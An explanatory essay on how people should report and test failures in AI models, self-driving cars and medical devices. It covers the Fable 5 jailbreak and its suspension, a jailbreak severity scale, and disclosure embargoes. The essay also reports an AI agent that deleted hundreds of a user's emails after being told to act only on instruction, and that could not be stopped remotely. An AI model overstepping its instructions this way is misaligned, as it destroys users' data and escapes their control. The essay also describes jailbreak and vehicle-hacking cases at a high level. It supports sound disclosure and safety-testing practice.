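In June 2026 a public claim and a private report about the same model had very different results. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, chiefly classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests, so that only requests that looked clearly safe got through.

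Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. It also argued that a user can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal without getting past the classifiers, which work separately. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), by contrast, treated the bypass as a fact and called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version".

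The other finding came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

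A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, to take both models down. At about 5:20 p.m., a letter arrived imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

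Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened before the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays this account and a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor cited unnamed sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing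 access or moving to fix the problem.

The evidence about the finding itself is better. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws, and that Fable 5 had done what software defenders need it to do. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

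Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic's description also changed a little. On 12 June it described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the exploit code appeared only in the longer account of 30 June.

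Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes this drawback. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the technique would burden defenders, though wrong if she meant that nobody could block it. The gain in safety is less clear, because the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is among the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

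Supporters of private reporting can point out that Amazon's researchers got Anthropic to make a change in under three weeks without posting anything. But Anthropic did not think the finding was serious, and it acted after the government had taken its newest product off the market. Few people who find a flaw can bring about that kind of government action. Keeping the evidence private also meant that customers lost the model because of a report they couldn't read. The technique didn't stay private for long, either. Anthropic outlined it in its statement the same evening, and by 15 June both Moussouris and Fortune (2026) had published the wording.

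### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about severity, which developers and officials had no common way to measure. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in July called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
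|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
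| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the recipe? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

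If Anthropic's tests of other models were sound, Amazon's finding would probably get level 0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which a level 0 result would have vindicated the company, so its choice of baseline deserves some scrutiny. Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds. But if every developer compares its model with its competitors' models, a dangerous ability can become common without any jailbreak scoring high.

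The discoverability score also makes a jailbreak's severity rating higher if a researcher posts it than if they keep it secret. This reflects the real risk, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But a researcher who reports privately may wait longer for a fix than one who posts publicly, unless reviewers use their power to raise the severity level.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with Anthropic's closed programme for weapons of mass destruction and conclude that outside pressure explains the difference more than the severity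 of the risk does. The timing is consistent with this, but the difference may also exist because publishing a software flaw helps its owner repair it, whereas publishing a method for making a chemical weapon gives potential victims no comparable protection.

### Many models and no complete fix

An embargo works best when one company has the flaw, few people know about it and a repair will end the danger. Jailbreaks often meet none of these conditions. If an input works on five companies' models, all five have to keep quiet, and the first to announce a fix may give attackers a hint about the other four. CERT/CC warns that an embargo's chance of failing "grows dramatically" as more parties join, and recommends shorter embargoes for such cases. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and Anthropic's policy asks finders to send a separate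 report to each company. A tool like FLARE-AI could at least deliver a report to all five on the same day. Downloaded copies of open-weight models may still be unfixed when the embargo ends.

Other people may find the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. When a second person independently reports a flaw, CERT/CC advises the company to consider moving faster, because attackers can probably find it too. By the same reasoning, keeping one of several hundred similar jailbreaks secret delays attackers only a little. Publishing one also helps skilled attackers less than it seems to, because they can find their own. But an unskilled attacker would gain a lot from a prompt that works when pasted in.

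Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so an embargo that lasted until the flaw was gone might never end. CERT/CC shortens embargoes for especially serious threats and lengthens them for flaws that need deep changes, but a weapons jailbreak can be both, so these exceptions don't settle how long its embargo should last. Developers can often block a particular technique long before they can fix the general weakness, however. Anthropic and the government needed 18 days to block Amazon's technique, well within CERT/CC's 45. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

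That makes a limited embargo workable. The finder and the developers agree on a date by which the developers should have blocked the specific technique. On that date the finder publishes evidence that the failure occurred and says which companies have responded, but withholds the instructions for reproducing it for as long as they remain dangerous. Without the instructions, readers have to take more on trust, but an independent clearinghouse that had reproduced the jailbreak could vouch for it. No such body exists for AI yet, although FLARE-AI can already pass reports to CERT/CC.

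### Users who do not know where to report

The man who takes warfarin has never heard of CERT/CC or an embargo. If he looks for somewhere to report the ibuprofen answer, he may find a thumbs-down button, but he might not learn whether anyone read his complaint. He may also find a bounty programme written for security researchers. OpenAI (2026) opened one to the public in March. It covers problems such as attackers hijacking a user's agent, which a researcher must be able to reproduce at least half the time, and it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but he would have to realise that the answer in his screenshot might qualify.

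Even an excellent reporting channel would not give him a good reason to wait before posting. An embargo protects people by keeping attackers from learning how to cause a failure, but the one he found can hurt people without an attacker. Every patient who asks the same question is already exposed, as software users are once criminals start exploiting a flaw. CERT/CC would end an embargo at that point. If he kept quiet for 45 days, other people on warfarin could take ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice. He can send his report to the company and post the screenshot on the same afternoon.

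Someone who asks an innocent chemistry question and gets usable weapon instructions should not post them, but may have no idea whom to tell. FLARE-AI's website lists 15 places to report and explains what each one accepts, but this helps only users who know about the website. The chatbot is the one place every user can find. A report button there could let users flag answers that might help someone cause serious harm, send those reports to a person, and give the user a receipt and a date by which to expect a reply.

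## The case against users running dangerous tests

Telling the company first does not protect people whom the test might hurt. Suppose a car driving itself brakes very late for a child at a crossing. The driver can send the company a description and his dashboard footage, or he can go back the next day to see whether the car does it again. The most restrictive view is that he should only report the failure and leave repeating it to someone with a closed track and a dummy.

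### Consent, safeguards and proof

The first objection is that pedestrians and other motorists have not consented to the test. Critics made the same complaint about a 2015 demonstration in which two researchers remotely disabled a Jeep on a public highway with a willing reporter at the wheel. A young child can't give meaningful consent. Parents can consent for a child to risks such as surgery, but normally because the child stands to benefit, and a child gains nothing by standing in front of a car.

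Amateurs also lack safeguards. The usual one is a driver ready to brake, but a car at 35 mph covers about 16 metres a second. A driver who takes one second to realise that the software isn't braking has already travelled those 16 metres, and needs roughly as much again to stop. Braking early is safer, but then the driver doesn't learn what the software would have done.

A safe result also proves very little. If a car hit one child in every 20, it would still stop in a single test 95% of the time, and in three tests in a row about 86% of the time. To be reasonably confident that it hits fewer than one in 100, a tester would need about 300 runs without a collision, which nobody would attempt with a child. A single collision is enough to show that the failure can happen, but that result is acceptable only if the tester uses a dummy.

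These objections suggest judging a test by whether everyone at risk has agreed to it, how much danger it creates for others, whether a safer test would answer the same question, and what the result could prove.

### Tesla, August 2022

On 9 August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group, released a television advertisement showing a Tesla Model 3 hitting a child-sized mannequin three times. The group said the car was using Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD), a test version of software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver stays ready to take over. More than 100,000 people were using it on public roads. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, wanted regulators to ban it. He runs a company that makes operating systems for cars and aircraft, so he may have been competing with Tesla, and he had just lost a Senate campaign devoted to the same issue.

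The group ran the test on a racetrack in California. By its account, cones marked a 120-yard lane with the mannequin at the far end. A professional driver accelerated to 40 mph, switched on FSD as he entered the lane, and then did not touch the wheel or pedals. The group reported that the car hit the mannequin at 24 to 27 mph.

The next day, Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’ that fails to realize FSD never* (2022) argued that the software had not been on. In the advertisement, the line on the car's screen that shows its planned path stayed grey, and the usual steering-wheel icon was missing. A car that nobody was driving would also have slowed from 40 mph by itself. The group produced a sworn statement from the driver and then more footage from inside the car. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, thought this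 footage appeared to show FSD working. Electrek agreed, but noted that in the first run the car prompted the driver to take the wheel and hit the mannequin at under 20 mph, which didn't match the published figures. So the software was probably on in at least some runs, but the group's advertisement and figures did not describe them accurately.

In a letter to O'Dowd on 11 August, *Cease and Desist* (2022), Tesla's lawyers called his claims defamatory and demanded that he remove the videos, publish a retraction within 24 hours and say who had paid for the tests. They said that FSD does recognise children and cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit body, in which two Tesla models had avoided child dummies. But those tests were part of the institute's ratings of automatic emergency braking, a different feature, so they did not address O'Dowd's claim about FSD.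 He refused to take anything down. McFarland's *Tesla ‘full self-driving’ debate escalates with legal threats, banned videos* reports that O'Dowd's group put another $2 million into promoting the video. Hetzner's *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (2022) reports that it had about a million views by 26 August.

O'Dowd also changed his method in response to critics. Some had said that the cones kept the car from steering around the mannequin, or that the driver had secretly pressed the accelerator. He released a second video, filmed on a residential street without cones and with the pedal in view, and the car hit the mannequin again. In October, according to The Dawn Project, its testers pulled a mannequin across a public road with a 55 mph limit and showed the FSD display on every run. This was better evidence than the racetrack film. But other drivers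 can enter a public road during a test unless it is closed, so the critics' requests for realism had also encouraged a riskier test.

Tesla owners had meanwhile begun to film replies. Some used homemade dummies, with mixed results. Franklin Cadamuro, a self-described Tesla fan in Toronto, built a "box boy" from old Amazon cartons. In one run, his car slowed, sped up again and hit it. In other runs, at higher speeds, the car steered around it. Jon Herrity, near Chicago, made a dummy by stuffing his daughter's clothes with newspaper and using a balloon for a head.

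Other owners tested their cars on their own children. McFarland's *People are now testing Tesla's 'full self-driving' on real kids* describes how Carmine Cupani of North Carolina had his 11-year-old son stand in a parking lot and film on a phone while the car drove towards him on FSD at 35 mph. It stopped well short of him. Cupani then repeated the test on a street with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. In California, Tad Park volunteered two of his children, one aged five, for a video published by Omar Qazi, another Tesla enthusiast. Park started each run from a standstill and said he would not be comfortable trying it at 40 mph with his kids. The car stopped every time. YouTube later removed several of these videos.

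On 17 August, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, responded that "no one should risk their life, or the life of anyone else," to test vehicle technology. Bloomberg's *Don’t Use Your Kids to Test Tesla’s Safety Features, NHTSA Warns* (2022) quotes the statement, in which NHTSA also told consumers never to create their own test scenarios, with or without children. MobileSyrup (2022) remarked that Tesla had called the mannequin videos unsafe but did not seem to mind the ones with real children. Tesla's letter predated most of those videos, but MobileSyrup was writing two weeks later.

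### Three tests compared

A year earlier, Consumer Reports (2021), an American product-testing organisation, had shown how professionals could run a dangerous test. Two men had just died in a Tesla in Texas, and local officials believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Two of the organisation's engineers tested whether their own Model Y would drive on Autopilot with that seat empty, and it drove up and down a half-mile closed track without giving a warning. Both were trained test drivers who knew Autopilot well, safety crews stood by, and the car never went faster than 30 mph. They told readers not to try it and said that the test offered no specific insight into the Texas crash. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the data recovered so far showed that Autopilot was off in that crash.

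| | Consumer Reports, 2021 | Dawn Project, August 2022 (racetrack) | Parents' videos, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Two trained employees took part | A professional driver took part, and nobody stood in front of the car | The drivers agreed, but children as young as five could not |
| Risk to others | Low: closed track, safety crews, 30 mph at most | Low: closed track and a dummy | High: a child in the path of a car moving at up to 35 mph |
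| Safer alternative | None that would answer the same question | None needed, since a dummy replaced the child | A dummy |
| What it could prove | That Autopilot can run with nobody in the driver's seat | That FSD can hit a child-sized object, if the software was on | That the car stopped on that occasion |

Parents who worry that a dummy may not look human to the software can use a better dummy, of the kind professional testers use, instead of a child. This worry is their best defence, since a car that hits a dummy might still stop for a child, and people raised it about Herrity's first mannequin. Popular Science's *YouTube removes video of Tesla superfan testing autopilot safety on a child* recounts that the car in Qazi's video faced child mannequins three times, then a grown man, and then a child. The car had already stopped for the mannequins and the man, so the last run endangered the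 child and added almost no evidence.

Park said he could brake at any moment, and nobody was hurt in any of the published videos. Herrity had filmed his own daughters walking in front of his car with FSD switched off, but he came to think even this was a mistake. "We really should not be testing with children," he told McFarland, because a driver might have a stroke or a heart attack and hit the accelerator. He bought an inflatable dummy and said only adults would help him in future.

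The professional test was also open to criticism. Consumer Reports published the steps its engineers had followed, so a reader could have tried them on a public road. It could instead have published the result and sent the steps privately to Tesla and NHTSA. The organisation later added that, on 27 May, the owner of a new Model Y had posted that his car's cabin camera could now detect an inattentive driver. Its experts thought this could be a major improvement, but the timing alone doesn't show that their test caused the change.

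### Agents and advice

The same criteria apply to software, where a safe substitute usually costs less than a racetrack. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, and she had to run to the computer it was working on because she couldn't stop it from her phone. When someone asked whether she had been testing its safeguards, she called it a "rookie mistake".

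Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a "toy inbox" the director had set up for practice. She hadn't fully worked out why it failed on her real inbox, but she thought the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and that her instruction got lost in the process. If she was right, anyone could look for the same failure in a test account filled with tens of thousands of dummy messages.

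A safe test can also mislead. Her practice inbox was apparently too small to trigger the failure, so weeks of good behaviour gave her false confidence. A test account needs to resemble the real one in every way that might affect the agent's behaviour, and even then a clean result doesn't prove that the agent is safe. The tester should also keep real people's addresses out of the account, because she can consent to losing her own mail but can't consent on her colleagues' behalf to the agent writing to them. She should be able to shut the agent down from the machine it runs on.

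Testing on a real account may be defensible if the possible damage is small and affects only the account's owner. For instance, an agent that mislabels messages would do little harm by mislabeling them again. If the damage could be worse and no realistic test account is available, the user can save the agent's log, describe what happened and let the developer reproduce the failure.

Nobody needs to follow a chatbot's advice to test it. If the man who takes warfarin swallowed the ibuprofen instead of only asking about it, he would put himself in danger and learn almost nothing, since many people who take a risky combination once don't bleed. The evidence that the combination is dangerous comes from medicine. A user also doesn't have to run a suggested command that might erase a disk. He can save the text for someone who understands it or, if he has to see what the command does, run it on a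 spare computer with nothing on it.

### When official testing is slow or absent

People who tell users to leave dangerous tests to the authorities assume that the authorities will run them. In August 2022, as McFarland noted, the United States had no performance standards for driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. NHTSA had a 2017 Model S with FSD at its test site in Ohio, but owners that month could not look up an official result for how FSD responded to children.

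Anyone can petition NHTSA to look into a possible defect, and US law requires a decision within 120 days (GovInfo). The agency has often taken much longer. An Associated Press review of the 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010 found that NHTSA had missed the deadline on 12 of them (Claims Journal, 2014). It faces no penalty for doing so. More recently, it took about three and a half years to reject a petition claiming that an electronic fault made Teslas accelerate suddenly. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the review began in June 2023 and the rejection came on 4 December 2026. Extra material sent as late as mid-2025 may explain some of the delay.

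The outcome of that case is another reason against home testing. NHTSA found nothing linking the alleged fault to the incidents it reviewed, and thought driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, had probably caused them. An owner who tried to provoke sudden acceleration in traffic would have endangered people to test for a fault of which the agency found no evidence.

Delay is harder to excuse after a fatal crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation that began in October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as glare. The agency took 17 months to move it to the next stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and believed that gaps in Tesla's data might have hidden others. Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting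 a report on it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it.

When a regulator is slow, users have good reason to publish evidence, but they often have it without staging a test. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones, with links to three videos. It opened a review 16 days later, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The review commits the agency only to deciding whether to investigate, which can take a long time, as the earlier petitions show. But the petitioner prompted the review without sending a car past a school to see whether it would speed again. NHTSA has also cited articles in *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes* among the allegations behind another investigation.

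Outsiders have a good reason to run a test when nobody official has done so, and the Dawn Project's racetrack film shows how they can do it without endangering a child. The group has since used dummies to test later versions of the software. *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that in one of these tests a new Model Y failed to stop in time eight times in a row. The group's hostility to Tesla is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, and anyone with a track and a dummy can do so.

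NHTSA's advice that consumers should never create their own tests therefore goes further than the argument requires, although a simple rule may be wise for people who overestimate their own driving. The argument rules out using children or unsuspecting strangers, staging a known failure on an open road, testing an agent on other people's data, and acting on advice the user already suspects is dangerous. Users may still ask a chatbot the same question again, run an agent in a test account, and publish footage of a failure they didn't stage. Homemade tests with dummies are harder to judge. A slow run in an empty private lot seems acceptable if only the driver is at risk. The same run doesn't seem acceptable on a residential street like the one in O'Dowd's second video, unless someone has closed the street, because a neighbour could step out or another driver could swerve to avoid what looks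 like a child.

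## Whether public demonstrations got cars and medical devices fixed

Risky tests are easier to defend if they get dangerous products repaired. Cars and medical devices are useful cases to check because US regulators publish letters, complaint counts and recall reports that show who knew about a flaw and when. In several famous cases, the company knew about the flaw long before the public did. Publicity helped mostly by bringing in a regulator, and it didn't always lead to a repair that worked.

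### General Motors and the Jeep

In the spring of 2010, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington told General Motors (GM) and NHTSA that they could take over a 2009 Chevrolet Impala remotely. Through OnStar, the car's built-in communications system, they could track the car, make it brake hard at high speed or disable its brakes. They described the attack in academic papers but left out the make and model, and they gave their code only to GM. According to WIRED, GM took nearly five years to protect its cars fully.

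GM responded to the report in 2011 by having Verizon, which carried OnStar's data, block the cars from connecting to unapproved servers. The researchers found that the block failed about once in every 10 to 12 restarts, and warned GM. GM adjusted the block, but the researchers could still repeat the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and for *60 Minutes* in late 2014. They taped over the car's logos both times, but a car website recognised the Impala anyway. Between November 2014 and early 2015, GM sent a wireless update to millions of cars. This complete fix began at about the time of the *60 Minutes* demonstration, but nobody has established that the programme prompted it.

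The researchers had in effect accepted an embargo with no end date. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, defended this, arguing that the problem was new to everyone and that publicity might have helped criminals rebuild the attack before GM could stop it. GM's security chief agreed that the company had not been ready in 2010. Savage had seen no evidence that anyone else discovered the attack, though he admitted that a government could have used it secretly. By 2015 he thought carmakers lacked resources and will rather than knowledge, and in its next study his team named every company whose products it had exploited.

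Charlie Miller, who with Chris Valasek remotely disabled the Jeep on the highway, said the academics' work in the GM case "didn't have the impact we wanted to have". In 2013 he and Valasek had shown that they could control a Toyota and a Ford through a cable. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*, Miller said that manufacturers "blew us off" because that attack required physical access. So they found a car they could attack over the internet and publicly named the model. WIRED published the story on 21 July 2015, and two days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

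WIRED later contrasted this response with GM's, which took five years. The magazine had taken part in the Jeep demonstration, so it was not a neutral judge, and Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness for much longer than two days. Its American arm, FCA US (2015), sent NHTSA a chronology that begins 18 months before the article. Two more dates come from Scientific American and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice that opened a follow-up inquiry.

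| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside security test finds the weakness, and the radio's supplier starts work on it |
| July 2014 | Fiat Chrysler puts improved software into new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek first contact the company |
| 15–16 July 2015 | The company tells NHTSA about an update for older cars, then releases it |
| 20 July | NHTSA receives the researchers' written report |
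| 21 July | WIRED publishes, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–23 July | The phone network blocks remote access, and the company files the recall |

Private reports had therefore led to fixes before anyone read about the Jeep. New cars had had better software for a year, and owners of older ones could get an update five days before the article appeared, though they had waited 18 months for it. US law gives a carmaker five days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect, but Fiat Chrysler maintained that this wasn't one. The company told Claims Journal that it contacted NHTSA after the researchers announced their plan to present the attack that August at Black Hat, a security conference. So the prospect of publication seems to have prompted the company to contact the regulator.

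The July update was also easy to overlook. Owners had to install it themselves from a USB drive or visit a dealer. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) points out that the company's notice did not explain that hackers had controlled a car.

After the article, the update became a recall, so Fiat Chrysler had to notify every owner and report its progress. It also mailed out USB drives. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as repaired, or nearly 99%. Sprint, the phone network, did more by closing the route the researchers had used, which protected every car at once without any effort from the owners. Sprint tested the block on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day, so it is hard to see why nobody had done this months earlier. Fiat Chrysler said it had not known the precise method until July.

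The recall can't be credited to the WIRED article alone. NHTSA had no owner complaints about the flaw and counted only the researchers' demonstration as evidence. But it had received their written report the day before WIRED published, so officials may have been reacting to the report, the press coverage or both. Fiat Chrysler was also days away from accepting a $105 million penalty for mishandling other recalls, which gave it an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

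The publicity alarmed some owners without cause. NHTSA later reviewed 30 reports from people who suspected that hackers had interfered with their cars. According to *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, 26 of them came in after the article, most were about things like the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed none. NHTSA also concluded that the repairs appeared to have worked.

The comparison between GM and Fiat Chrysler is imperfect because carmakers learned a lot about security between 2010 and 2015. In July 2015, GM took about two days to fix a flaw in its OnStar phone app that another hacker was about to present at a conference. A public deadline can hurry a company that knows how to make the repair. Publicizing GM's earlier flaw in 2010 might only have alerted criminals to a weakness the company had no quick way to remove.

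### What videos of driverless cars changed

Unlike Miller and Valasek, who gave NHTSA a technical report, a passenger usually has only a phone video. On 22 June 2025 Tesla began a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. Riders' videos soon showed one car moving from a turning lane into a lane of oncoming traffic and another apparently speeding. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch.

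NHTSA had already asked Tesla about its plans for driverless cars in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), dated 8 May. After the launch, NHTSA said it was gathering information about the incidents, in a statement that Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) quotes in full. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) notes that NHTSA routinely makes such requests. On 1 July, NHTSA asked about the size of the fleet and the use of remote operators, and tried to arrange a ride. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month*, Tesla replied but asked for confidential treatment. The videos clearly prompted NHTSA to ask questions, but outsiders can't tell whether they also led Tesla to change the software.

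Ordinary complaints mattered more than public demonstrations in the investigation that NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025 into Teslas that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, of which 44 came from owners' complaints to the agency, 11 from crash reports that companies must file, and three from press articles. NHTSA didn't list social media videos as a source, although millions of people may have seen some. By December, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints and one more media report. It demanded vehicle logs, videos, software versions and a timeline of each crash, evidence that no passenger could have supplied.

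NHTSA also found a repeatable failure that nobody had staged. Working with Maryland police, it found that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, and it understood that Tesla had since taken action there. This may be a narrow fix, like Google's blocked photo label, since the roughly 2.9 million cars under investigation drive through many other intersections. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla released an FSD update in the week news of the investigation broke, but the timing doesn't show that the update dealt with red lights.

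Videos can have more effect when somebody submits them formally. A 2026 petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones linked to three videos, which account for three of the four incidents in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Footage may also be some of the only evidence the public can inspect. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes where the* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes with driver assistance on. In both reports, Tesla redacted the account of the crash and the software version, claiming they were confidential business information.

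The clearest case of a video starting an investigation concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In autumn 2025, footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo with nobody at the wheel driving around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car passed near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report of this one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to the company.

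NHTSA acted on one incident because it reasoned that, with Waymo's cars driving about two million miles a week, similar incidents had very probably happened before. Atlanta's school district had in fact reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), and Austin's district documented 19. Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, cited the Austin figure in an email asking Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall in early December and filed it on 10 December 2025.

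The recall did not end the problem. Waymo finished installing its new software on 17 November, but Austin's schools reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had updated the cars, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A school official lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but said in an article held by the Oregon Legislature that two or three more violations followed. Critics of amateur experiments recommend this kind of controlled testing, yet it did not produce a reliable fix. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin, including some on 12 and 14 January 2026.

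On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the November 2025 update, but that the total is withheld from the public filing. This doesn't prove that the cars got worse, because school districts were by then watching for violations and the agency had many months of incidents to collect after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that the company's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

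The Atlanta footage led to an investigation, which probably hastened a recall. The schools' continuing records then showed that the repair was inadequate. A single viral video filmed before the repair could not have shown that.

### Insulin pumps and pacemakers

Waymo can send its cars another update, but the maker of an insulin pump may have no safe way to change the software in pumps that patients already wear. In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at the Black Hat conference that he could alter his own pump's settings by sending it wireless commands. An insulin overdose can kill. He experimented only on his own equipment and at first withheld the manufacturer's name. Later that month he named Medtronic, complaining that it had not taken his findings seriously. The company considered the risk to patients very low.

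Politicians reacted faster than Medtronic. Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to look into wireless medical devices. In 2012 the GAO recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, pay more attention to deliberate attacks. The FDA published guidance on security in new devices in 2014. Radcliffe's demonstration probably contributed to this, but it did not help people already wearing the older pumps.

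Two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, later reported serious weaknesses in Medtronic's older MiniMed pumps. In August 2018 Medtronic and the US government warned patients about one of these weaknesses and explained how to switch off the remote-control feature it depended on. The researchers wanted a stronger response, so they built a phone app that could make a vulnerable pump withhold insulin or deliver a dangerous dose. They showed the app to FDA officials in June 2019 but did not release it.

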